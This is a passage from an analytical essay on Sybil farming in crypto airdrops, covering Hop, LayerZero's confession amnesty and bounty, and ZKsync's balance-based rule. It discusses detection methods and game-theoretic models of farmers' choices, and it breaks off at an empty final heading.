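These shares do not measure how common each trace is among farmers in general. Organisers commonly treat the same traces as evidence when they decide whether to accept a report, so farms without them were less likely to enter the data. Even with this selection, nearly half of the accepted reports had no address that had funded more than 80 percent of the group.

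Traces that connect wallets also change the farmer's sum, because finding one wallet can expose the others. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* models the extreme case, in which the farmer loses everything if anyone detects a single wallet. If each wallet is worth *A*, costs *k* and escapes notice with probability *x*, and if detection brings a penalty *F*, then the expected profit from *n* wallets is

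*U*(*n*) = *xⁿ* · *n* · *A* − (1 − *xⁿ*) · *F* − *k* · *n*.

If each wallet earns a $131 award, costs $10 and has a 98 percent chance of escaping detection, and the only penalty is losing the awards, a farm's expected profit peaks at about $1,940 with 41 wallets. With 100 wallets it drops to about $740, because the farmer loses every award if any wallet is found, and the chance that all 100 escape is only 13 percent. If the wallets were unconnected, so that the farmer lost only the awards of those found, 100 wallets would bring an expected profit of over $11,800.

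Hop's farmers also ended up facing a penalty, because Arbitrum refused to pay wallets on Hop's list. Arbitrum's median award was worth about $1,725 at launch, about five times the highest award in Luo and colleagues' table.

### Searching without a tip-off

Luo and colleagues started from groups already reported, while Liu and Zhu tried to find groups using Hop's data. Liu and Zhu's method first compares what wallets did and then checks how they got their money.

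They write each wallet's activity as a sequence, such as "send, add liquidity, stake". They then turn the sequence into the set of all its ordered pairs: send before add liquidity, send before stake, and add liquidity before stake. The similarity of two wallets is the number of pairs they share divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. A second wallet that only sent and then staked has one pair, which the first wallet shares, so their similarity is one third. This measure tolerates a random extra action, which farmers sometimes add as camouflage. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups similar wallets and leaves the rest ungrouped.

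Within each group, the method searches transfer records for two patterns. In a radial pattern, one treasury wallet funds all the others. In a sequential pattern, each wallet passes the money to the next. In one radial group, 20 wallets each moved almost exactly one token at a time, mostly between the same two networks, and the treasury moved about two.

On Arbitrum, the first step produced 24 clusters and left 1,146 wallets ungrouped, and on Ethereum it produced 65 and left 2,845. Liu and Zhu could not calculate an error rate because no list of known farmers existed to test against. They gave examples instead, which don't show how many farmers the method missed or how many honest users it flagged.

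Later projects published lists of excluded wallets, and researchers began to train detectors on them. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) trains a program on labelled examples, using the timing of each wallet's key actions and the shape of its transfer network. *ZAPs* (2026) uses two detectors to score wallets individually and also searches for groups of wallets that share a first funder and behave alike, because each wallet in a coordinated farm may look normal on its own.

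Funding networks and shared funders can't help identify a farmer who has left no financial links. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) compares wallets by behaviour alone. It translates each wallet's transactions into a string of symbols and tests how well two strings compress together. If the second adds little to the compressed file, the two wallets have behaved similarly. The method found candidates with no financial connection to any known group. When the researchers used wallets' later behaviour to search for matches in an earlier period, the nearest matches were still mostly Sybils, but the top ten contained fewer of the specific Sybils they were looking for.

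Li, Chen and Cai (2026) argue in *From Slang to Standards* that the accuracy figures for these detectors can't be compared. There is no agreed definition of a farmer, so each project labels wallets by its own standards. When a detector is trained and tested on one project's list, its accuracy measures how well it reproduces that project's labels, including the mistaken ones.

### Whether farmers changed their methods

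The wallets within a farm seem to have had less similar transaction counts at LayerZero than at Hop two years earlier, as we would expect if farmers had learned from Hop. In two thirds of Hop's farms, the wallets' counts were uniform to within 2 transactions, while only a third of LayerZero's farms were uniform to within 5.

But wallets in the LayerZero reports made 129 transactions on average, far more than at Hop, and a fixed allowance is proportionally stricter for larger numbers. A wallet with 136 transactions in a group that averages 129 fails the LayerZero test at 5 percent above average, while a wallet with 9 transactions in a group that averages 7.5 passes the Hop test at 20 percent above. Relative to their averages, LayerZero's farms may have been as uniform as Hop's. Their dollar volumes did vary widely, but this could reflect either deliberate variation or two years of changing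 balances and prices.

The comparison of sequential transfers gives the opposite result, but it is no more reliable. The LayerZero data do not include the wallet that received each transfer, so Luo and colleagues had to treat transfers within a group as linked if they matched in value and time. Busy wallets will produce more of these matches by chance.

The two samples also came about differently. Both consist of farms an earlier search had missed, but LayerZero's earlier search went further. LayerZero barred reports on wallets already on a list it had drawn up with the help of Nansen and another firm, and it had given farmers time to turn themselves in. Removing the obvious farms first would make the remaining ones look more careful even if no farmer had changed their behavior.

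There is better evidence that farmers respond to news of rewards. Sequential transfers at Hop jumped in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press was listing projects that might soon have an airdrop. At LayerZero they jumped after the company announced its airdrop in December 2023, while the average value per transfer fell.

Whinfrey believes farmers have also learned to hide. In 2023 he told DL News that farming was "an industry, not a collection of scrappy hackers" and that detection was probably "a losing battle". He suspected the best operations used several exchanges and randomised their behaviour. He had run one of the most open searches for farmers and had no obvious reason to play down its success, but nobody can check his suspicion by counting farms that leave no trace.

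### Genuine users who look like farmers

Every trace used to identify a farm can also have an innocent cause. Liu and Zhu note that many people get their first tokens from the same exchange, which makes the exchange look like a treasury funding hundreds of wallets. People who follow the same online tutorial perform the same actions in the same order. Requiring both shared funding and matching actions helps less at a service like Hop, which offers few actions, because strangers who use the same exchange may also behave alike. Liu and Zhu suggest adding wallets' activity on other services, where strangers are more likely to differ.

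Even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose the 10,253 wallets Hop's team removed all belonged to farmers and the other 32,805 all belonged to genuine users. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the genuine users' wallets would have excluded 1,640 of them.

For its first airdrop in 2022, Optimism, another network built on top of Ethereum, initially required more activity from wallets that fit a suspicious pattern instead of excluding them. The Optimism Foundation's *Airdrop 1* says that this filtered out attackers while preserving "many real users". After the announcement, people reported farmers who had got through, and the foundation removed about 17,000 more wallets. It shared their 14 million OP tokens among the remaining recipients.

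The Defiant's *Optimism Foundation Cracks Down On Airdrop Farmers* reported how many wallets were removed on each ground. Community members identified almost 2,100, activity on Ethereum exposed nearly 9,000, and activity on Optimism exposed more than 11,000. These figures add up to only about 5,000 more than the number of wallets removed, so most wallets were identified by just one kind of evidence.

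The foundation published the excluded addresses but not the filters, arguing that "teaching sybils how to become undetectable is not in anyone's best interest." The worry was reasonable, but keeping the filters secret meant that excluded users couldn't see what they had to rebut, and the foundation offered them only a feedback form. One of them complained of being excluded despite having used crypto since 2016, donated to public projects and paid heavily to test Optimism "on a few accounts". Running several accounts made this person a Sybil by a strict definition, though by an ordinary one they were an enthusiast. Publishing the filters would have let people argue about which definition to use, even though it would not have settled the question.

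Farmers can use a formal appeals process too. Tevaera's *Sybil Filtering* describes one in which users could challenge their exclusion, but those who failed lost tokens across all their accounts, including their main one. This penalty discourages farmers from appealing, but it also discourages honest users who aren't sure they can prove that two wallets belong to two people.

Li and colleagues propose looking for evidence of innocence from the start. They surveyed experts and drew up 15 indicators, four of which count in a wallet's favour: long-term natural activity, a varied set of valuable assets, a clear link to an identity, and natural trading behaviour. These would probably have helped Optimism's complainant. They would do little for newcomers with one cheap token and no public identity, who are common in an airdrop meant to attract new users.

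Wrongly listing a wallet as a Sybil does more harm when projects share their lists. In 2022, Liu and Zhu were already objecting that later projects had copied Hop's list. They thought this was unfair to wallets that didn't show both similar activity and a regular pattern of transfers. Someone Hop wrongly listed lost an award worth perhaps $100, and could then lose a much larger one at Arbitrum without doing anything further.

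## LayerZero: an amnesty for farmers and a bounty for reporting them

Two years after Hop paid outsiders to report farmers, LayerZero, the company behind the cross-chain messaging system of that name, began by asking farmers to report themselves. Nearly 6 million wallets had used the system by then. The company had announced an airdrop of its token, ZRO, in December 2023 without saying who would qualify. It took a snapshot on 1 May 2024, and on 3 May it offered to let farmers keep 15 percent of the tokens they would otherwise have received if they confessed within 14 days.

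### The offer

Mitch (2024) set out the deal in *Addressing Sybil Activity*, a post on LayerZero's site, and wrote that the tokens should go to "durable" users, those most likely to keep using the system. Farmers had until the end of 17 May to report themselves, and LayerZero promised to ask no questions. They had to connect each wallet to a website and sign a message proving that they controlled the wallet. Those with too many wallets to do this by hand could report them in bulk through an interface.

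LayerZero backed the offer with two threats. After the deadline, it would publish a list of the farmers it had identified, and those who had not confessed would get nothing. It would then open a bounty, paying anyone who exposed a farmer missing from the list 10 percent of that farmer's intended allocation and leaving the farmer with nothing.

### When confessing pays

Luo and colleagues modelled the farmer's choice. Let *R* be the allocation a farmer receives if nobody catches them, *s* the share they keep by confessing, and *p* the chance of detection as the farmer sees it. Confessing brings *sR*. Staying silent brings *R* with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise nothing, which averages (1 − *p*)*R*. The farmer has already paid for the farm, so its cost doesn't affect the choice. Confessing pays when *sR* ≥ (1 − *p*)*R*, or

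*p* ≥ 1 − *s*.

At *s* = 0.15, a farmer should confess only if they think the chance of detection is at least 85 percent. A farm due 10,000 ZRO would keep 1,500 by confessing. Staying silent would bring 3,000 on average if the chance of detection were 70 percent, but only 1,000 if it were 90 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the allocation, so farmers could use it before LayerZero published its allocation rule in June. Farmers who dislike risk would confess at a somewhat lower chance of detection.

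This condition has an awkward consequence for the project. If farmers judge the risk correctly and care only about the average result, the ones who confess are those who would have kept 15 percent or less by staying silent. The amnesty then gives them at least as many tokens as they would have got past the filter. The project gains only if farmers overestimate the risk, if they will give up tokens for certainty, or if their confessions save work or help to expose other farms. (Developers who train AI models to admit misbehaviour face a similar problem in deciding how much a confession should earn.)

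Farmers could also choose which wallets to confess. Suppose a farm has 40 wallets with an obvious common funder, each with a 95 percent chance of detection, and 60 well-separated wallets, each with a 30 percent chance. Confessing only the 40 earns the farm the equivalent of 48 full allocations on average, compared with 44 for confessing none and 15 for confessing all 100. So farmers mostly give up wallets the project was likely to find anyway.

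Luo and colleagues assume that each confession makes the remaining farmers more worried about detection, which is plausible because analysts can learn from confessed wallets what a farm looks like. In the model, farmers believe their chance of detection is *p* = *p*₀ + *φ*Σ, where *p*₀ is the chance if nobody confesses, Σ is the fraction of farmers who confess, and *φ* is the strength of the effect. If *p*₀ = 0.5 and *φ* = 0.4, then *p* is 50 percent when nobody confesses, and every farmer does best to stay silent. When everybody confesses, *p* is 90 percent and every farmer does best to confess. Both outcomes are stable, and the tipping point between them is where farmers expect 87.5 percent of farmers to confess.

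The paper also gives a formula for the best share to offer, but it is unreliable. Luo and colleagues derive it by treating the tipping point as the fraction of farmers who will confess. A larger *s* lowers the tipping point, so the formula implies that a more generous amnesty brings fewer confessions.

Kenton Prescott of Sense Finance, quoted in Unchained, observed that farmers could not tell how good LayerZero's filter was and that the company was using that uncertainty against them. He also called the scheme a "clever way to force the prisoner's dilemma on sybilers," which is less accurate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by confessing whatever the others do, but a farmer who felt well hidden had no such reason to confess.

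### Why the bounty was smaller than the amnesty

A farmer can also collect the bounty by having a friend report the farm and share the money. If the bounty *b* is larger than *s*, this can pay better than confessing. But the farmer has to wait until the bounty opens, and the project may put the wallets on its own list first. If the chance of that is *q*, the plan brings (1 − *q*)*bR* on average.

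If the bounty had been 25 percent, as at Hop, and the amnesty share 15 percent, any farmer who put *q* below 40 percent would have done better to wait for a friend's report than to confess. With *b* at 10 percent, waiting could never be better than confessing, whatever farmers believed about the list. Luo and colleagues do not state this condition, but it follows from their account of the farmer's choice.

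A smaller bounty does not entirely stop farmers from having friends report them. After the amnesty closed, a farmer who had escaped the list but thought later detection at least 90 percent likely would still prefer being reported by a friend to staying silent. The bounty would then work as a second amnesty at a lower rate, and LayerZero would still have saved 90 percent of the allocation. But a smaller bounty also makes real bounty hunters cheaper to bribe. To outbid the bounty, a farmer had to offer more than a quarter of the award at Hop but just over a tenth at LayerZero.

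Bounties can also tempt people to create the thing they are paid to find. The LayerZero Foundation, which managed the distribution, prevented this by accepting only reports of activity from before the snapshot, so nobody could open new wallets and report them for the bounty.

The same protection does not extend to later airdrops, and LayerZero planned more of them over the following three years. If farmers expect another amnesty, they can count on keeping *sR* even when detection is certain. A farm is then worth starting whenever it costs less than 15 percent of its expected allocation.

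### What the numbers count

Press reports on the campaign mixed up several different counts.

| Wallets | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| Nearly 6 million | Wallets that had used LayerZero |
| Over 2 million | Suspects in the first analysis |
| 803,093 | Entries on the preliminary public list |
| About 100,000 | Wallets whose owners confessed |
| Roughly 1 million | Wallets judged to be Sybils by June |
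| 1.28 million | Wallets eligible in June |

On 13 May, four days before the deadline, LayerZero Labs chief executive Bryan Pellegrino announced that farmers had confessed to "up to 100,000" addresses, according to the news site ForkLog. The final number was somewhat higher. Meanwhile LayerZero, working with Nansen and the risk management firm Chaos Labs, had flagged more than two million wallets. Qureshi reported in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* that the team then tightened its criteria to avoid labelling genuine users. That left 803,093 wallets, about 13 percent of all those that had used LayerZero.

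Under the LayerZero Foundation's bounty rules, this list combined self-reported wallets with those the analysts had found. About one entry in eight was self-reported, and the analysts found the other 700,000 or so. Some outlets wrongly presented the whole list as the result of the amnesty. Adebajo's *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters* credited the self-reporting program with identifying over 800,000 addresses, and crypto.news described the list as coming "from the self-reporting phase".

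The low share of confessions is what one would expect if most farmers thought their chance of detection was below 85 percent. The owners of the 700,000 wallets would have done better to confess, unless they successfully appealed. But this doesn't show that staying silent was a mistake on average, because these counts leave out the farmers who escaped detection.

Qureshi reported in *LayerZero Announces 1.28 Million Wallets Are Eligible For Airdrop* that by June, Pellegrino put the number of Sybil wallets at roughly 1 million and eligible wallets at 1.28 million. Of the 6 million wallets, that leaves about 3.7 million, which probably missed out because they had done too little. The LayerZero Foundation set a minimum allocation of 25 ZRO in its main pool of 55 million ZRO. Paying that minimum to all 6 million wallets would have taken 150 million ZRO, so the minimum must have worked as a cut-off.

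The foundation reported that confessions, bounties and its own searches kept about 10 million ZRO from Sybil wallets. This was 1 percent of the total supply and nearly 12 percent of the tokens in the first distribution. Spread over a million wallets, it averages only 10 ZRO each, well below the minimum allocation. Fewer than half of those wallets could therefore have been due anything from the main pool, and the rest would have received nothing from it even if nobody had flagged them.

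It is unclear how much of this the bounty hunters contributed. The count of Sybil wallets rose by about 200,000 after the preliminary list, but Nansen and Chaos Labs kept searching during that time. Luo and colleagues' data on reported farms cover 7,681 addresses in 198 groups, but may include only some of the successful reports. Adebajo wrote that LayerZero had published a list of successful hunters and would start paying them on 25 July, but gave no total. Even if bounty hunters had accounted for all 10 million ZRO, a 10 percent bounty would have cost only about 1 million ZRO.

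### The flood of reports

The bounty opened on 18 May as a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within a few hours LayerZero received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024). Pellegrino described "waking up to a warzone" and suspended the bounty for a day or two.

Anyone could file a report for free, and a successful one could pay well. Each report had to cover at least 20 wallets, and only the first eligible report on a wallet earned anything, so people had a reason to file quickly and check later. Some of the accused tried to get their accusers' GitHub accounts removed on the grounds that they had knowingly posted false information. ForkLog reported that some accusers admitted opening new accounts and publishing new lists. The bounty thus gave people another reward to pursue with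 multiple accounts, the practice LayerZero had set out to stop.

Pellegrino proposed that each reporter put up a bond of 0.02 ETH, about $60. Suppose reporters lose this bond if LayerZero rejects the report. If a successful report earns *V*, the bond is *B* and the chance of acceptance is *a*, filing pays when *aV* > (1 − *a*)*B*, or

*a* > *B* / (*V* + *B*).

The smallest valid report covered 20 wallets. If each was due the minimum of 25 ZRO, the bounty was 50 ZRO, or about $200 at the token's opening price of roughly $4. A $60 bond would deter hunters who thought such a report had less than a 23 percent chance of success. For a report on 1,000 wallets, the same bond would deter only those who put the chance below 0.6 percent. A flat bond is therefore weakest at deterring the reports that can harm the most people. A bond of $3 per accused wallet would keep the threshold at 23 percent for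 reports of any size.

LayerZero received some large reports, including one of almost 20,000 wallets that a team called hireus.eth put together with less than a week's work. The team said it had generated some of the text with code because writing about each wallet by hand would have been impossible. It supplied no transaction records, arguing that most of the clusters were obvious at a glance. If LayerZero had accepted every wallet, the team would have earned at least 50,000 ZRO, worth about $200,000 at the opening price.

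Such reports shifted most of the work to the reviewers. The foundation's rules required methods that were easy to verify and had a "low risk of misclassifying real users", but the reviewers still had to check them. The foundation kept sole discretion over which reports to accept.

*The Airdrop Wars*, a post on the blog *Mark My Words*, claimed that people were fabricating evidence by sending tiny sums to random wallets and then reporting those wallets. Such a transfer links strangers' wallets, so it could make a genuine user look like part of a farm. The post identified no wallet or transaction. The foundation's rules should have made the trick useless, because a transfer sent in mid-May came after the snapshot, but reviewers would have had to check the date, and they had thousands of reports to get through.

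Hunters could also extort people by demanding payment for not reporting them. A farmer would have had reason to pay, and so might an honest user who doubted an appeal would succeed. Press coverage of the bounty described false accusations but no confirmed case of extortion.

### What counted as a Sybil

Mitch's post gave five examples of Sybil activity:

- Running tens, hundreds or thousands of addresses for "industrial farming".
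- Creating a "valueless" NFT (a digital collectible) only to move it between blockchains.
- Using popular "sybil farming" applications such as Merkly, L2Pass and L2Marathon.
- Sending one cent back and forth between blockchains.
- "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil."

Only the first example requires more than one wallet. The next three describe cheap activity that a person with a single wallet could do, and the last is circular. LayerZero used the same word both for people who pretended to be many users and for people whose activity it considered worthless, but a search for linked wallets can find only the first group.

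In June, LayerZero's foundation based the main allocations on the fees each wallet had paid, and it cut the weight of worthless NFT transfers and transactions below $1 by 80 percent. Activity that the company had called Sybil behaviour in May therefore still counted, at a fifth of its normal weight. Someone with one wallet who had confessed to using Merkly could have given up 85 percent of their allocation, even though the published rule only discounted some of their transactions.

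The vague wording makes more sense as part of the threat. An amnesty saves tokens when people overestimate their chance of detection, and a definition that might cover anyone encourages that mistake. But it also frightens honest users, because the condition *p* ≥ 1 − *s* depends on how likely people think they are to be flagged, not on whether they farmed. A careful farmer with well-separated wallets might stay silent while an ordinary Merkly user, who had just seen the application named in the announcement, confessed. If analysts then treated the confessions as examples of farming, they would also learn to flag people like that user.

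Merkly was a particularly awkward example because, according to *The Airdrop Wars*, it was the second most popular application built on LayerZero, and the company had listed it on its applications page and promoted it on social media. The experts whom Li and colleagues surveyed later agreed on different signs, which concern how a person runs their wallets rather than which application they use. These include running automated scripts, activating new wallets in batches and quickly gathering the proceeds in one place.

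### Rules that came after the activity

On 3 May, two days after the snapshot, users learned what LayerZero regarded as Sybil activity. They did not learn how it would calculate allocations until June. Critics found this especially unfair because the company had benefited from the activity it now condemned. Zach Rynes, a prominent crypto commentator, argued that farmers had helped LayerZero test its infrastructure and boosted its early adoption figures, Unchained reported. Qureshi noted that activity had tripled in a single month in 2023 after Arbitrum's airdrop. In April of that year, LayerZero raised $120 million at a valuation of $3 billion. Another critic objected that a system open to everyone was now flagging people for using it in certain ways.

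The company answered that the tokens were meant to secure future users and that it owed nobody payment for past transactions. "If you are a real user doing real things, you should be fine," Pellegrino wrote. The foundation also pointed to how many people expected a reward. 957,640 users had made more than 50 transactions, and 1,075,590 had used more than 15 blockchains. Few people ordinarily need 15 blockchains, so these numbers support the company's claim that activity alone no longer identified committed users. Farmers would have known which numbers to raise next if the criteria had been published earlier.

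Traffic after the snapshot supports the same conclusion. Daily messages fell from 348,000 on the day before it to 31,000 on 17 June, according to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024). The Block attributed the drop to Sybils leaving. But the preliminary list covered only 13 percent of wallets, so either those wallets had been extremely active or many other people had also been active mainly for the reward. Traffic returned to about 300,000 messages a day the week claims opened, perhaps partly because recipients were moving their new tokens.

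Announcing the allocation rule late is easier to defend than announcing the definition late. A project can keep a formula secret and still treat everyone who used its service as a legitimate user. LayerZero went further and told people, when they could no longer do anything about it, that using an application it had promoted might be misconduct.

The allocation rule also reduced the need to know who owned which wallet. The foundation set a minimum of 25 ZRO and a maximum of 5,000. If allocations between those limits were proportional to fees, as the foundation's description suggests, a farmer below the maximum gained nothing by splitting fees among wallets. Splitting the same fees among a hundred wallets risked putting every one below the minimum. LayerZero's farmers had spread their activity across many wallets before they knew the rule, and some of them probably lost more to the minimum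 than they would have lost to the filter.

Just before claims opened on 20 June, LayerZero announced that recipients would also have to donate $0.10 per token to a fund for Ethereum's developers. Lefteris Karapetsas, a former Ethereum engineer, objected that "a forced donation is wrong", The Block reported. Pellegrino replied that anyone who objected did not have to claim: "This is not something you own, it's something being offered."

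That reply is hard to reconcile with the amnesty. Farmers who confessed gave up 85 percent of their allocation in return for a promise of the rest, and that promise was worth less if the company could add conditions later.

LayerZero later changed its plan for unclaimed tokens as well. According to CryptoPolitan's *LayerZero concludes ZRO token claim period, announces redistribution to eligible users*, Pellegrino had said in June that they would go to everyone who had already claimed. When the claim period ended, the company limited them to claimants who had used LayerZero since the token's launch. Coinlive reported that these active users would receive a share in proportion to their original allocation. They would also divide the inactive claimants' share, according to the transaction fees each active user had paid since the launch. Wallets identified as Sybils got nothing, and tokens still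 uncollected after 30 days went to the foundation.

People who had claimed their tokens and left could fairly complain that the company had gone back on its word. But the new rule measured durability more directly than anything LayerZero had tried in May, because it checked whether people stayed after receiving their tokens. It was also very easy to pass, since a farmer who had escaped the filter needed only one transaction after the launch to qualify. Anyone hoping for a similar bonus after the next airdrop now knows to make one.

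## ZKsync and Optimism: rewards decided after the fact

LayerZero published its allocation rule after the rewarded activity had ended. People in crypto call this a retroactive reward, but they also use the term when voters decide what finished work was worth. ZKsync, another network built on top of Ethereum, took the first approach and applied a hidden formula to a year of wallet balances. Optimism took the second and asked selected voters to judge software projects. ZKsync depended on secrecy because farmers can aim at a formula if they learn it in time. Optimism could state its goals openly because voters can refuse to pay for work that merely looks useful.

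### A fake token on a private exchange

Matter Labs, the company behind ZKsync, opened its main network, ZKsync Era, in March 2023 without a token. Farmers assumed one would come. In The Block's interviews, published two weeks later, Auri named ZKsync as one of their targets.

Messias and colleagues, who did part of their study while working at Matter Labs, describe a much more extensive campaign that July, which lasted nine days and used a token called Gemstone. The organiser created the token, presented it as an airdrop and sent it to more than 20,000 wallets they controlled. The wallets traded it on an exchange that the organiser had also built and whose code nobody else could read. About 99.5 percent of the supply was distributed in those nine days. Of that, 95 percent passed through the fake exchange, and nearly all of it ended up in a single address. The token was worthless, but the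 trades left a record of more than 20,000 apparent users.

Haig reported in *zkSync Airdrop Farmer Deploys 21,877 Wallets* that the community manager of a blockchain game exposed the scheme in September. By then Era had handled 29.6 million transactions in 30 days, almost as many as Ethereum's 30.2 million, but it held only $399 million in deposits, compared with $5 billion on Arbitrum. Haig noted that many observers attributed the activity to farmers. A rule like Arbitrum's, which gave points for transactions and for the number of programs used, would have paid many of them.

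### Paying for balances

In June 2024 ZKsync gave away 3.675 billion ZK tokens, 17.5 percent of the supply. Under the official rules in ZK Nation's *ZK Airdrop*, 89 percent went to users and 11 percent to developers and other contributors. ZKsync decided eligibility from a snapshot taken on 24 March 2024, exactly a year after the ZKsync Era network opened.

To qualify, a user's wallet had to have brought money onto Era and met at least one of seven criteria. These included using ten different programs, trading ten different tokens, and supplying any amount to a lending or trading pool. According to ZK Nation's *It's Your Turn to Govern ZKsync's Future*, each further criterion a wallet met increased its award. But the award itself started from the wallet's average balance over the year:

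*B* = (1/366) × Σ (*w*ₜ + 2*p*ₜ),

where *w*ₜ is the dollar value sitting in the wallet on day *t* and *p*ₜ is the value in lending and trading pools, which counted double. In one of ZK Nation's examples, Alice held $100 for 50 days and then $200 for the last 200, which gives an average of $122.95. Bob brought $1,000 only 25 days before the snapshot and put half of it in a pool, which gives $102.46. Bob had five times as much money as Alice but a lower score.

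According to ZK Nation's *ZK Token FAQs*, farmers had expected roughly equal awards per wallet, so they had opened many wallets with very little in each, while ordinary people keep most of their money in a few accounts. A rule based on balances would therefore favour ordinary users without anyone having to identify the farmers. Wallets due less than 450 ZK got nothing, and no user's wallet could get more than 100,000 ZK. The tokens freed by these limits went to the remaining wallets and raised the smallest award to 917 ZK, or about $211 at the first-day price of $0.23.

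Balances alone would also have excluded real people with little money, as ZK Nation admits. It therefore multiplied the awards of wallets that showed other signs of a human owner, such as holding certain digital collectibles or having kept at least half of an earlier airdrop from Arbitrum or Optimism for more than 90 days. The FAQs compare three real wallets, nicknamed after characters from *Game of Thrones*:

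| Wallet | Criteria met | Average balance | Eligible collectible | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catelyn | 3 | $50 | Yes | 5,239 ZK |
| Jon | 3 | $50 | No | 1,040 ZK |
| Eddard | 3 | $30 | No | 0 (340 ZK before the minimum) |

Catelyn's collectible was worth an extra 4,199 ZK, or about $966. A collection needed a median trade price of only $25 to be eligible. Owning such a collectible was treated as a sign of being human, but it was very cheap to copy and worked only because nobody knew about it. Anyone who knew in advance could have multiplied their money many times over. Messias and colleagues warn that insiders may know the criteria before everyone else.

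Judging by the figures, the rule also still rewarded splitting money across wallets. If awards rose in line with balances, Jon was due about 567 ZK before the leftover tokens went out, and the leftovers added roughly 470. They added 467 to the smallest award, so apparently every qualifying wallet got about the same bonus, whatever its size. If so, someone who kept $4,000 on Era for the whole year, met three criteria and had no multiplier would have received around 46,000 ZK in one wallet, or around 92,000 by spreading the same money across 100 wallets. Farmers mostly missed this chance because they didn't know they needed about $40 in each wallet.

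ZKsync searched for linked wallets only at the end, and cautiously. It grouped wallets that had sent funds to the same deposit address at an exchange, or had received similar sums from a common source at about the same time. It excluded groups of more than 20 wallets, one of which had 1,029. ZK Nation accepted that more farmers would get through so that it would wrongly exclude fewer people.

### The complaints

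By June 2024 Era had more than 6 million wallets, according to Human Passport's *One week later a zkSync TGE retro* (2024). About 695,000 qualified for the airdrop. DL News' *Binance tries to mollify ZKsync users left out of airdrop* reported many complaints from people who said they were longtime users and had received little or nothing. Matter Labs called the complaints a "massive, coordinated, Sybil misinformation campaign" run by thousands of bots. Disappointed farmers had a reason to pose as wronged users, but the rule was also bound to exclude real users.

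Other critics thought the airdrop had been too soft on farmers. In crypto.news' *ZKsync faces community backlash over lack of anti-Sybil measures*, the investor Adam Cochran argued that scripts could easily meet the seven criteria, while a normal person might use a few applications and hold a handful of tokens. Mudit Gupta, security chief at the rival network Polygon, called it the "most farmable and farmed airdrop ever." An account that tracks Sybils estimated that 135 million ZK, about 4 percent of the users' share, would go to wallets on LayerZero's list. The estimate leaves out farmers LayerZero missed and includes any wallets it listed by mistake.

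Cochran is right about the criteria but overlooks the balance requirement. A script that met all seven criteria with $4 in the wallet would normally have earned nothing. The farmers who did well had money. The Daily Hodl's *‘Airdrop Hunter’ Receives $753,000 Worth of ZK Tokens Before Depositing Into Binance* (2024) describes one who collected about 3 million ZK, some 30 times the cap on a single wallet, through 85 wallets. ZKsync would have excluded a cluster of that size if it had found it, so its search evidently missed this one.

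ZK Nation replied that a rule based on activity would have been far worse. It argued that professional farms behave so much like real people that most can't be detected, and that their wallets will always outnumber real ones. It also pointed out that it had never said activity would count. Many people had relied on websites that scored wallets by the measures used in earlier airdrops, and those who scored well felt cheated. Their reaction supports ZK Nation's case to some extent, because it shows that the rule surprised people who had prepared for a different one.

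The exchange Binance then gave 200 ZK each to 52,500 people who had missed out, on conditions that included having made at least 50 transactions on Era. The tokens were worth only about $46 per person, but the giveaway rewarded transaction count, a measure ZKsync had rejected, so farmers had some reason to keep piling up transactions.

### Why secrecy wears out

Farmers have had plenty of practice guessing hidden rules. The exchange dYdX opened claims for its airdrop in September 2021, a year after Uniswap's. Messias and colleagues cite it as an airdrop that farmers had prepared for before any announcement. By early 2022 the comparison site Finder had a guide to retroactive airdrop farming for the year ahead. Barzani's strategies drew especially on airdrops that had published a clear checklist, according to The Block.

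Farmers don't need to guess well, either. Suppose a wallet costs $10 to run and earns $200 if it qualifies. Farming is then profitable if the chance of qualifying is above 5 percent. Even if only one project in eight holds an airdrop, which is within Barzani's estimate, a farmer profits by guessing the rule correctly for just over 40 percent of those airdrops. A secret rule therefore offers little protection if it resembles earlier ones.

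ZKsync's rule worked as well as it did because it differed from Arbitrum's. But ZKsync then had to publish the rule to answer complaints and let people check their awards, so the next project's farmers could read it too. They now know to leave some money in each wallet and to keep part of every airdrop. Leaving $40 in a wallet for a year costs perhaps $2 in lost interest. Celestia, another blockchain project, rewarded people for contributing to software on GitHub, and Messias and colleagues expect farmers to respond with fake contributions. ZKsync's own awards for developers required at least 25 contributions to a set list of projects. Designers can catch farmers out with each new measure only once, and they will eventually run short of measures that are both new and sensible.

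### When hiding the rule helps

The idea that secrecy deters gaming is much older than crypto. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this idea with an employer who needs a worker to do two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier, the worker dislikes risk, and pay rises linearly with measured performance on each task. If the employer publishes the rates, the worker neglects the harder task. The employer can instead announce two possible pay schemes, one favouring each task, and choose between them at random without telling the worker which one applies.

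For example, suppose a worker has ten hours, and needs $1 an hour to make up for the effort of task A and $2 an hour for task B. If both tasks pay $10 an hour, the worker is left with $90 after effort by spending all ten hours on A and $85 by splitting them evenly, so the worker does only A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether A pays $20 an hour and B nothing, or the reverse. Ten hours on A still leave $90 on average, but the worker either gains $190 or loses $10. The even split leaves $85 for certain. A worker who would give up more than $5 to avoid that gamble will now prefer the split.

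The drawback is that workers usually can't remove all of the risk by balancing their effort across tasks, and the employer has to pay them for bearing the rest. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks or hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done.

Farmers fit this model badly. Someone who farms 20 projects at once can afford to lose on most of them, so uncertainty about any one rule has little effect on them. An organic user with a single wallet can't spread the risk this way. The model also assumes that effort on either task is useful to the employer. Farmers who don't know the rule tend to do a little of everything that earlier airdrops rewarded. That is the balance the employer in the model wants, but a network gains nothing from variety if the transactions are worthless.

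### When it backfires

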